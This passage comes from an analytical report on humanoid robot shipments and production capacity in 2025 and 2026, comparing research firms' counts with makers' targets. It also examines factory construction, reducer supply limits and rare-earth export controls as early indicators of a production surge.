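American makers shipped far fewer robots. Chan reports that Omdia puts Tesla and the Californian start-up Figure AI at a few hundred or fewer each. Counterpoint Research attributes nearly 5% of its total, or just under 800 robots, to Tesla. Tesla kept most of its robots, so a count of installations might include machines that a count of shipments would leave out.

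### The first nine months of 2026

Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates more than 22,000. Forbes points out that both firms rank the same five companies in the same order and give Unitree 31% of the market. The two biggest makers account for most of the gap of roughly 2,900 robots, AgiBot for 1,300 and Unitree for 1,100, so small makers that one firm overlooked explain little of it.

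AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, later presented Counterpoint Research's figure of 9,700 as his company's own deliveries, according to 聯合新聞網's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026). The number probably came from AgiBot originally, in which case Counterpoint's estimate is not an independent check on the company.

A third count is about twice as high. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 for the same six months. That is hard to reconcile with the leading makers' own figures. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) covers the company's output from 2023 to 12 August 2026. Subtracting the 6,500 it built in 2025 leaves at most 11,500 for 2026. Even if Unitree shipped all of those in the first half of the year and AgiBot shipped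 9,700, other Chinese makers would have had to ship almost 19,000 to reach the committee's total. Counterpoint Research's count attributes only about 5,300 to all other makers worldwide. The committee may have used a much wider definition of a humanoid.

The newest figures are for the third quarter. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Where a research firm published only a market share, the table converts it into a number of robots.

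| Maker | Omdia, 2025 | Counterpoint Research, 2025 | Smart Analytics Global, first half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research, first half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 5,100 | 8,400 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | about 4,300 | 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 1,000 | just over 800 | – | about 970 | about 3,200 |
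| Galbot | – | – | – | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Leju | – | about 800 | – | 650 | – |
| Booster Robotics | – | – | – | – | about 850 |
| Tesla | A few hundred or less | just under 800 | – | – | – |
| World | 13,000 | 16,000 | 19,100 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

Unitree's accounts provide a check on its robot count that does not depend on how a shipment is defined. The company joined the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026, and its prospectus contains audited results for 2023 to 2025. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that its revenue from humanoids rose from about 3 million yuan in 2023 to 107 million in 2024 and 868 million in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the company's count of 5,500 robots for that year gives an average of just under 158,000 yuan each, or roughly $23,000. This is a plausible price, so the accounts support the count.

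Unitree's total revenue rose by 49% in the first half of 2026, to 1.15 billion yuan, while the number of humanoids shipped worldwide almost quadrupled. If humanoids still brought in 51% of revenue, as they did in 2025, Unitree earned between 84,000 and 99,000 yuan per humanoid, depending on which count of its shipments is right. The company was probably selling cheaper models or charging less for the same ones. In either case, the number of robots shipped could rise sharply while customers' spending rose only moderately.

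### A doubling time of six months

The growth rates for the first half of 2026 imply that humanoid shipments double about every six months, and Counterpoint Research's totals are consistent with this. Shipments reached 22,000 in that half-year, up nearly 300% from a year earlier, which implies about 5,500 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting those from the 2025 total leaves about 10,500 for the second half.

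The third quarter was slower. Makers shipped an average of 11,000 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 and 16,000 in the third quarter. The middle of the third quarter comes four and a half months after the middle of the first half, so the doubling time was

4.5 × ln 2 / ln(16,000 / 11,000) ≈ 8.3 months

One quarter is weak evidence, especially as both totals are rounded minimums. But AgiBot's own milestones also suggest that growth slowed. In March, the company described its growth as exponential. It built its 10,000th robot at the end of that month and its 20,000th in September, or roughly 5,000 a quarter, the same pace as in the first three months of the year.

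UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes robots for car plants, accounted for more than half of the rise in the third quarter. It shipped about 3,200 robots that quarter, up from an average of fewer than 500 a quarter in the first half. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) attributes the jump to a new range of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. The same report says that the theme-park operator Chimelong will have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint Research expects, Chimelong will have received up to 2% of them. Because one new product or one customer can still visibly change the world total, the market does not yet have a dependable trend.

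Denain and Rivière give two reasons to doubt that the six-month doubling will continue. Doubling production from half a million robots is much harder than doubling it from a few hundred, because it requires half a million more buyers. And most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many robots companies would buy to do useful work. Extending recent growth to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, close to the number of cars made worldwide, but they call this projection very speculative. In their own scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches 200,000 a year.

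They also say that the trend is "not zero evidence". Humanoid production has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and makers have hardly begun to build automated production lines. A six-month doubling time is a stronger early warning if it lasts. At that pace production quadruples in a year, so the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 imply about 4,000 in 2024, and doubling that number took only about 4,000 more robots. Two more years of this growth after 2026 would take shipments to around 900,000 a year, more than research laboratories and theme parks could buy.

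### Announced targets and what came of them

Companies announce targets before anyone can count shipments. The table lists prominent targets alongside the latest results. It uses Counterpoint Research's shipment figures for Unitree and UBTECH, and the higher of the two estimates for Tesla in 2025.

| Maker and date | Target | Due | Result | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, March 2025 | 5,000 robots | End of 2025 | Under 800 | Under 16% |
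| Tesla, March 2025 | 50,000 robots | End of 2026 | No published count; production line started in October | Probably under 5% |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Thousands at work in its own and partners' plants | End of 2026 | First production-quality robots in training in October | Almost certainly missed |
| Tesla, October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week | End of 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| Figure AI, early 2025 | 100,000 robots | Within four years | 350 to 500 by April 2026 | Under 1% |
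| Agility Robotics, 2023 | Factory for 10,000 a year | No date | 150 to 500 a year | 1.5% to 5% |
| Unitree, March 2026 | 10,000 to 20,000 robots | End of 2026 | About 11,200 by September | 112% of the lower figure, 56% of the higher |
| UBTECH, raised by August 2026 | 5,000 robots of its Walker S series | End of 2026 | About 4,100 of all models by September | At most 83% |
| Matrix Robotics, June 2026 | Able to deliver 5,000 robots | End of 2026 | A few hundred made by June | Under 20% by June |
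| AgiBot, by August 2026 | Revenue above 10 billion yuan | 2027 | Nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026 | About 40% at that pace |
| Unitree, 2026 prospectus | Factory for 75,000 humanoids a year | After a two-year build | Not yet due | – |

Tesla's record is the worst among the large makers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, set the targets of 5,000 and 50,000 for its humanoid, Optimus. Tesla has still not published a price or how many robots it has made, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Counterpoint Research's rankings give a rough upper limit on its shipments. The fifth-largest maker shipped 650 robots in the first half of 2026 and about 800 in the third quarter. Tesla was outside the top five both times, so by Counterpoint's count it shipped fewer than 1,450 in nine months. Even if Counterpoint missed robots that Tesla kept, reaching 50,000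 would have required Tesla to build most of them in the last quarter, on a production line that had only just started.

Tesla's announcements also show why the start of production is a poor milestone. In January 2026, Yeniçağ's *20 bin dolarlık gelecek* reported that Tesla had begun producing the robot. In October, Tesla announced that production had begun on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, and described these robots as its first of production quality. Both accounts may be accurate, but anyone tracking only production starts would have counted two.

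Musk now wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is more than all makers shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) calculates that this would be 1.04 million robots a year. But Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Musk told investors "the initial curve is a shallow slope".

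The first robots from the Fremont line will practise tasks in what Tesla calls an Optimus Academy. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots in the academy and to begin deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. A research firm that counted only outside sales could therefore miss the whole first year of an expansion.

Figure AI has increased production quickly, though from a very low level. DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı* reports that the company went from one robot a day to one an hour in four months, a 24-fold increase. It also says that Figure would make 55 robots that week, about eight times the seven a week it made at the earlier rate, so the factory evidently did not run around the clock. The article gives the total so far as more than 350 in one place and more than 500 in another. To reach 100,000 by early 2029, Figure would have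 to average about 36,000 a year from the time of the article, three times its factory's target capacity of 12,000 a year.

### Which promises companies have kept

An announced target commits a company to very little. A factory's nameplate capacity requires at least some building and machinery, but the owner can leave most of it unused. Agility's plant, for example, makes at most 5% of the number of robots it was built to make. A signed order commits both the customer and the maker, although the customer may still cancel. A stock-market prospectus carries the most legal risk, because regulators can punish a company for false statements in it.

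A company's production, orders and claimed capacity can differ widely, as they did at Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up. Chan reports that by June it had made only a few hundred robots and had about 1,000 orders. It said it could deliver 5,000 by the end of the year, depending on orders. Its existing orders were therefore a much better guide to demand than its claimed capacity.

Unitree's planned factory is the only output target in the table that comes from a prospectus, and it is too early to judge. The prospectus's warnings that growth might slow and profits might fall have proved reliable, and the prospectus itself gives early evidence of both. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 68%, far less than in 2025, and profit excluding one-off items fell by 53%. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 70% and net profit fell by 17%, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly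 revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. Companies have to disclose such risks in a prospectus, but not when they announce a target at a product launch.

The size of the increase a target requires may matter more than the type of promise. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports an informal 2026 target from Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing. To meet it, the company had to ship 1.8 to 3.6 times as many humanoids as in 2025. UBTECH's original goal of 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots was two to three times its total shipments for 2025, and the company raised the goal during the year. Tesla's target of 50,000 was more than 60 times its 2025 output, and Matrix would have needed to make more than ten times as many robots as it had ever built. In this small sample, companies have met or come close to targets of up to about four times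 the previous year's shipments, and have missed or fallen far behind much larger ones.

This also explains much of the difference between Chinese and American makers. Chinese companies look more reliable partly because the large ones had already sold thousands of robots and set targets only a year ahead. American companies started from a few hundred robots or fewer and announced goals that would have needed a new industry. Their products also differ. Unitree's main model is a small robot that laboratories can buy now, while Tesla wants to build a full-size machine that can work in a factory for long periods without repairs. The example of Matrix suggests that Chinese start-ups without an established product can be as optimistic as American ones.

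Past results give little reason to treat announced targets as an early warning. In 2025, Tesla's targets implied that it alone would ship as many humanoids in 2026 as all companies together now seem likely to ship. Mid-year changes to targets are more useful. UBTECH, for example, already had several months of orders and deliveries to go by when it raised its target from at most 3,000 robots to 5,000. Many established makers raising their targets in the same quarter would be a better sign of a surge than any single goal for 2030.

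### Analysts' forecasts

Analysts' forecasts have been more accurate than executives', though some for 2026 have been too low. Bank of America forecast 18,000 humanoid shipments for 2025. That was 38% above Omdia's count, 12% above Counterpoint Research's and almost exactly what Xinhua's figures imply, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which count is used.

The forecasts for 2026 were further apart. Chan reports that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 in China. The top five makers in Counterpoint Research's ranking, all Chinese, shipped roughly 32,500 robots worldwide by the end of September. The comparison is imperfect because some of these robots went abroad and because Morgan Stanley, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep for their own use. Even so, the bank's estimate for the year was probably too low. The exchange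 also says the bank has raised its forecasts repeatedly.

In August, Counterpoint Research forecast that more than 50,000 humanoid robots would ship worldwide in 2026. To reach that, makers need to ship only another 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third. Smart Analytics Global expects around 60,000 (GDN Online, 2026), but it counted only 19,100 in the first half, so makers would have to ship more than twice as many in the second. If its count stays about 13% below Counterpoint Research's, makers would need to double their shipments between the third and fourth quarters to reach 60,000. A total of 54,000 to 60,000 on Counterpoint Research's count seems most likely, which would make its forecast slightly low.

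Forecasters expect much slower growth in later years. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million shipments by 2030, IDC slightly more, and Morgan Stanley 446,000 in China alone. Growth from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 is about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. If shipments kept doubling every six months, they would reach 15 million in 2030. Omdia's forecast extends furthest, to nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). Tesla's goal for the end of 2027 is twice what IDC expects from all makers in 2030.

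These long-range forecasts can change quickly. In October 2026, the bank JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). It cited Wang Xingxing's view that a breakthrough in AI for robots might come within one to three years, where he had earlier said it could take up to ten. This looks like exactly the sort of revision that might give early warning of a surge. But JPMorgan also raised Unitree's expected share of the world market, from 8% to 21%. The two forecasts imply almost the same world total:

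41,000 / 0.08 ≈ 510,000

111,000 / 0.21 ≈ 530,000

JPMorgan had become more optimistic mainly about Unitree, and only slightly about the number of humanoids. It expects about as many robots worldwide in 2028 as IDC expects in 2030. By the end of 2027, shipments should begin to show which forecast is closer. Makers would ship about 100,000 humanoids that year at 70% growth, or more than 200,000 if shipments kept doubling every six months.

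### China's warning about overcrowding

Chan reports that the Chinese government publicly warned in 2025 that humanoid makers were at risk of a bubble because commercial use was lagging. China had more than 140 makers and over 330 models that year. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH shipped roughly 11,700 of the 14,400 humanoids that Xinhua attributes to Chinese makers. That would leave about 2,700 for the other makers, an average of about 20 each.

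Morgan Stanley counted more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million) of humanoid robot orders in China in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies. At the bank's average price of $46,000, that sum would buy about 6,400 robots, nearly half of the year's Chinese shipments. A government can raise orders to support an industry even if the robots have not become more capable, so a jump in Chinese shipments might reflect a change in policy.

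In 2026, regulators slowed stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examined whether revenue from state-backed projects reflected real commercial demand, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. AgiBot began the listing process in Hong Kong in July but had reportedly put the plan on hold by October. Unitree's share price rose by 629% on its first day of trading, then fell by almost 55% and rose again by more than 65% within two weeks. Share prices are available every day, but swings this large make them almost useless for judging how many robots companies will need.

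If the bubble burst, dozens of makers could close without much effect on shipments, since the five largest account for about 85% of the market. Unitree's prospectus warns that weaker demand for short-term robot rentals could push makers to cut prices. Shipments might then rise for a while even as revenue fell, and a government that tracked only the number of robots might mistake a struggling industry for the beginning of a boom.

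In October, AgiBot proposed a measure of the work robots do, called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by how efficiently they produce. Robots that are in storage or operated remotely by a person would add nothing. But others could check the result only if AgiBot published the hours and explained how it measures efficiency, and they could calculate a world total only if other makers used the same method.

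## Robot factories and the components that limit them

Makers need more factories and parts before they can ship many more humanoids. Denain and Rivière examined both constraints in an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, which estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that ordinary managers and workers would run the expansion. They left out robots that build robots, which would matter only after the first waves of production. Their estimates therefore fit the early years of a surge, when a warning would be most useful.

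### Growth in peacetime and in war

Denain and Rivière also cover four types of robot that companies already make in larger numbers than humanoids. The growth rates in the last column follow from their doubling times.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
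| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds (four-legged robots) more than the trend for humanoids, because it has a larger base and customers buy quadrupeds for practical jobs such as inspection and security. Falling prices have helped sales. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so we can learn little about factories from their large number.

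To estimate the effect of a demand shock, Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. The figures are yearly multipliers, so 2.8 means production grew to 2.8 times its level a year earlier. The last column is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
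| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière settle on a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which covers four of the six cases. Synthetic rubber is far above this range because the industry started from almost nothing, and even with government money it took four years to build. FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, are below it. That low speed-up is hard to reconcile with the growth they also report in FPV production, from small workshops to over 2 million drones a year.

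Their humanoid scenario puts the shock at the end of 2027, with production at 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. A nine-month doubling multiplies production by about 2.5 a year, and the shock would raise this to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production would reach

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 8.6 million

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

which they round to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year. If FPV drones were the better guide, the result would be only about 5 million. For robotic arms, the same speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 would cut the doubling time from eight years to somewhere between 10 and 20 months.

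Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether these comparisons are optimistic or pessimistic. Wartime governments could order carmakers to build tanks, but no robot company can order them to build robots. However, a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of the six products did.

### How long a factory takes

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after ground-breaking. Denain and Rivière assume a best case of six to nine months for a new plant in China if money is not a constraint, although ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric cars in eight to ten months.

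Denain and Rivière estimate how much floor space humanoids need from Agility's factory, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the plant could really make 60% of that:

10,000 × 0.6 / 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the result is at least plausible. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take

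10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

They equate this to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which they take to be 5.5 million square feet. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) puts the Texas plant at over 10 million square feet, in which case about 11 would be enough.

The density of 0.09 robots per square foot is a discounted target that no factory has yet demonstrated. Agility's actual output of 150 to 500 robots a year is 12 to 40 times lower per square foot. Humanoid Guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise* reports that the Californian company 1X plans to make 10,000 robots a year at its plant, which covers 58,000 square feet according to Walter's *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots*. That would be 0.17 robots per square foot, nearly twice Denain and Rivière's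 0.09.

We can use these densities to check a company's production claims against the size of its factory. Tesla is adding about 5.2 million square feet to its Texas site and says its robot factory there will eventually make 10 million Optimus robots a year. Even if the robot factory took up the whole expansion, it would have to make 1.9 robots per square foot a year to meet that target, over 20 times Denain and Rivière's figure. At their density, the same space would yield about 470,000 robots a year, and at 1X's planned density about 900,000. The expansion is evidence that Tesla intends to make many robots, but it doesn't support the claim of 10 million a year.

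Labour is a weaker constraint. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Agility planned 500 staff for its 70,000-square-foot factory. At the same staffing per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 790,000 people. Larger plants would surely need fewer workers per robot, but even the upper estimate of 120,000 is less than a sixth of that number.

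### Why reducers would run short first

A reducer lets a fast but weak motor turn a slow, heavily loaded joint such as a knee. If the motor turns 3,000 times a minute and the reducer has a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns 30 times a minute with 100 times the motor's torque, less a small loss to friction. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers, and they have to be precise because any slack at the hip causes a much larger movement at the foot.

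Robot makers use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one. This type is used in joints that bear a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. A cycloidal reducer has an off-centre disc that rolls inside a ring, and is common in elbows. A strain wave gear has a thin, flexible toothed ring that bends as it turns, which makes it compact enough for wrists and fingers.

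Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number that goes into one robot. Companies make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid in their design has six. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and it has four:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about 30 times the number of humanoids that companies made in 2025. The table gives the ceilings for the parts most likely to run short.

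| Component | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave gears | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | – |
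| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust them. The true ceilings for motors, screws and sensors are probably higher than the table shows, because public data on their production are scarce. But each ceiling assumes that one type of robot gets the entire world supply, whereas makers of humanoids, quadrupeds and other machinery would all compete for it.

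That competition could begin soon. The quadruped ceiling implies that each machine uses four planetary reducers. If Denain and Rivière's trends hold, companies will be making 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now. Reducer makers will therefore need to expand somewhat to support even ordinary growth, so such expansion would not by itself show that a boom is starting.

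Dexterous hands would lower the ceilings considerably. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that hands of this kind could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. The shortage would then probably move to strain wave gears, of which companies make about 12 million a year and a simple humanoid uses 12. If all 100 actuators in a pair of hands needed one as well, current output would be enough for only

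12,000,000 / 112 ≈ 107,000 humanoids a year

Finger joints also need much smaller gears than existing factories make. But a robot can move boxes in a warehouse without jointed fingers, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software.

Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and need no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily at low profit margins. According to The Robot Report, Figure AI has claimed that its suppliers can easily make enough parts for 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. The consultancy McKinsey is less confident. Its *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many of the most critical parts as still at an early stage for large-scale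 production. Both could be right, since 100,000 robots over four years is far below even the ceiling set by reducers.

### What companies could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which fits suppliers' current expansion plans. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a demand shock. They combine this range with factory construction times to estimate yearly production rates at the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

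| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparisons because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. The middle column may still be too high if it has to hold for humanoids and quadrupeds at once. With today's designs, the two together would need 62 to 120 million planetary reducers a year, or 21 to 40 times current output. A 10- to 30-fold expansion could meet the lower end of that range but not the upper end.

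If humanoid production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 without a demand shock. That is slightly more than Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a shock, so production of 3 million in 2030 would not show whether one had happened. In 2028 the two cases would look even more alike in the shipment data, but they would differ in how many factories were under construction and how many reducers their owners had ordered.

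People who expect superintelligent AI to direct the expansion think it could go much faster. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's estimate, guessed that companies would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of such AI, reasoning that bottlenecks have not stopped SpaceX from moving seemingly five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. The guess is more plausible than it sounds, because five times the speed would fit five years of growth into one, and five years at the top of the wartime range would take 200,000 humanoids to about a billion. At the bottom of the range, the result would be only about 100 million. A billion humanoids would also require 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as companies make now.

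Others expect delays that a production estimate leaves out. Cotra and Lee discuss Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose technology works but which will still need years to expand, partly because it has to build factories and win approval from regulators. Robots in homes or on public streets could face similar delays, although robots inside their owner's factory probably would not.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that general-purpose robots are the right machines to count. He points out in *Toward deep automation* that simple specialised devices already make most of the motions in mass production. A task with 1,000 motions could be done by 1,000 robots that each perform the whole task, or by a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. In his example, a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, so the chain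 does 1,000 times as much work per dollar. If AI made such chains quick to design, a shortage of reducers would limit humanoids but not production, and reducer makers would be the wrong suppliers to track.

### What an observer could see, and when

Tesla's robot factory in Texas is the best recent example of how visible factory construction is. Tesla wants to start high-volume production there in the summer of 2027, and the table counts back from July of that year.

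| Date | What became visible | Months before production |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | A report that work on the site is starting | 20 |
| 13 March 2026 | A permit application to the county fire marshal | 16 |
| April 2026 | An aerial photograph of the site in Tesla's quarterly letter | 15 |
| 27 May 2026 | The first steel | 14 |
| 31 August 2026 | State building filings with dimensions | 10 |
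| 17 September 2026 | An almost complete steel frame | 10 |

The earliest entry comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Building Massive Optimus Robot Factory at Giga Texas* (2025), and the permit application comes from AutoSpies' *Tesla Files Plans For Ecological Paradise At Terafab Factory Location*. Tesla had already told its shareholders about the factory, so the early sightings confirmed a public plan. That confirmation is still useful, given Tesla's record with announced targets. Permit documents put the cost of the whole expansion at $5 billion to $10 billion, and a company is much less likely to abandon a project once it has put up most of the steel frame.

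The outside evidence on Tesla's Optimus factory is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Teslarati's *New drone video shows Tesla’s Optimus Factory reaching a turning point* (2026) says that people have followed the site almost entirely through drone flights by one man, Joe Tegtmeyer. He also filmed the first steel, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s dedicated Optimus factory construction officially underway at Giga Texas* (2026), and found the state filings, according to Basenor's *Giga Texas Adding Optimus Factory and Chip Fab Facility* (2026). Tesla North says construction started in November, while Teslarati dates the ground-breaking to late March. Basenor's *Tesla's Optimus 10M/Year Factory Raises First Steel Structure* (2026) reports that crews were clearing the ground in November and foundation equipment arrived only by April, which explains the difference. A permit for 5.2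 million square feet does not show how much of the space is for robots, because Tesla is also planning a chip factory there.

A new factory in China would give much less warning. If it took six to nine months to build and an analyst took a month to notice the site on satellite images, five to eight months would remain before trial production. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. A surge in humanoids is therefore most likely to begin in China, where construction would give the shortest notice.

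Growth inside existing buildings is even harder to see. Figure increased its production rate 24-fold at a plant it already had. The 1X factory is about the size of an American football field and would be easy to overlook among warehouses. Tesla converted its Fremont plant without putting up a steel frame that could be filmed, but it had to stop making two car models there. Tesla announced early in 2026 that it would phase them out, according to Dir.bg's *Китай затруднява плановете на Илон Мъск за хуманоидния робот Optimus*. NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics* dates the start of Optimus production to August, roughly six months later, although Tesla did not announce the start of its high-volume lines until October. If several carmakers closed profitable lines to make room for robots, that would be a strong signal, and customers and workers would notice it at once.

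Suppliers may show a surge earlier than assemblers do. *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Tesla staff were visiting Chinese makers of sensors and motors before the Fremont lines started. Such leaks are too irregular to serve as an indicator. Filings by listed makers of reducers and screws would be better, because these companies normally tell investors about large new plants. Plans to quadruple the world's reducer output by 2030 would only match what Denain and Rivière already expect, but plans for a tenfold increase would be hard to explain without a demand shock.

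The suppliers would need machines to cut gears and grind screws. Japanese machine-tool orders were already rising very fast in September 2026, but a national total does not show whether the machines will make robot screws or car engine parts. The data would have to list orders for gear-cutting and screw-grinding machines separately, preferably by the buyer's industry.

### Magnets and export licences

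According to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026), a humanoid has about 30 motors, whose magnets are made from rare earths (a group of 17 metals) and weigh about 4.5 kilograms in total. The article draws on a piece about a rare-earth company, so the weight may be an overestimate. Magnets in motors that run hot also need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep them from weakening. China produced around 69% of the world's rare-earth oxides in 2024, according to NDTV Profit. It also does over 90% of the refining.

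Magnet exports would be a poor measure of humanoid production, because humanoids use so few magnets. China exported 57,390 tonnes of magnets in 2025, according to Metalnomist's *China's rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026). At 4.5 kilograms each, all of that year's humanoids contained about 72 tonnes, or 0.13% of that amount. Half a million humanoids would need about 4%, which ordinary changes in demand from carmakers could easily hide. Production would have to reach 10 million a year to need most of what China now exports. Magnet exports also exclude the magnets in robots built in China, and Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, finds that Chinese policy encourages companies to export finished products.

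Cutting off the magnets can still stop a robot maker quickly. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and a few weeks later Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus production. Magnet exports fell sharply that spring and recovered in June and July, according to S&P Global (2026). Over the whole year they were down only 1.3%, so the annual figure barely shows the disruption.

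The licences are still in force. China has suspended only a wider set of controls, announced in October 2025, and the suspension lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also tightened controls on exports to Japan early in 2026, and in July it barred 14 European companies from receiving magnets and other goods with military uses without special permission, as S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026) reports. Japan is one of the few other countries that make these magnets, so S&P Global expects the restrictions on it to affect buyers elsewhere.

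Licence applications could be an early indicator, since a company that planned to make far more robots would have to apply for far more magnets. But the applications go to the Chinese government. Sanderson finds that Beijing uses the system to gain "full control and visibility" over production and exports of certain rare earths. Chinese officials might learn of an American robot maker's planned expansion months before American officials did, while the public would see only the customs totals.

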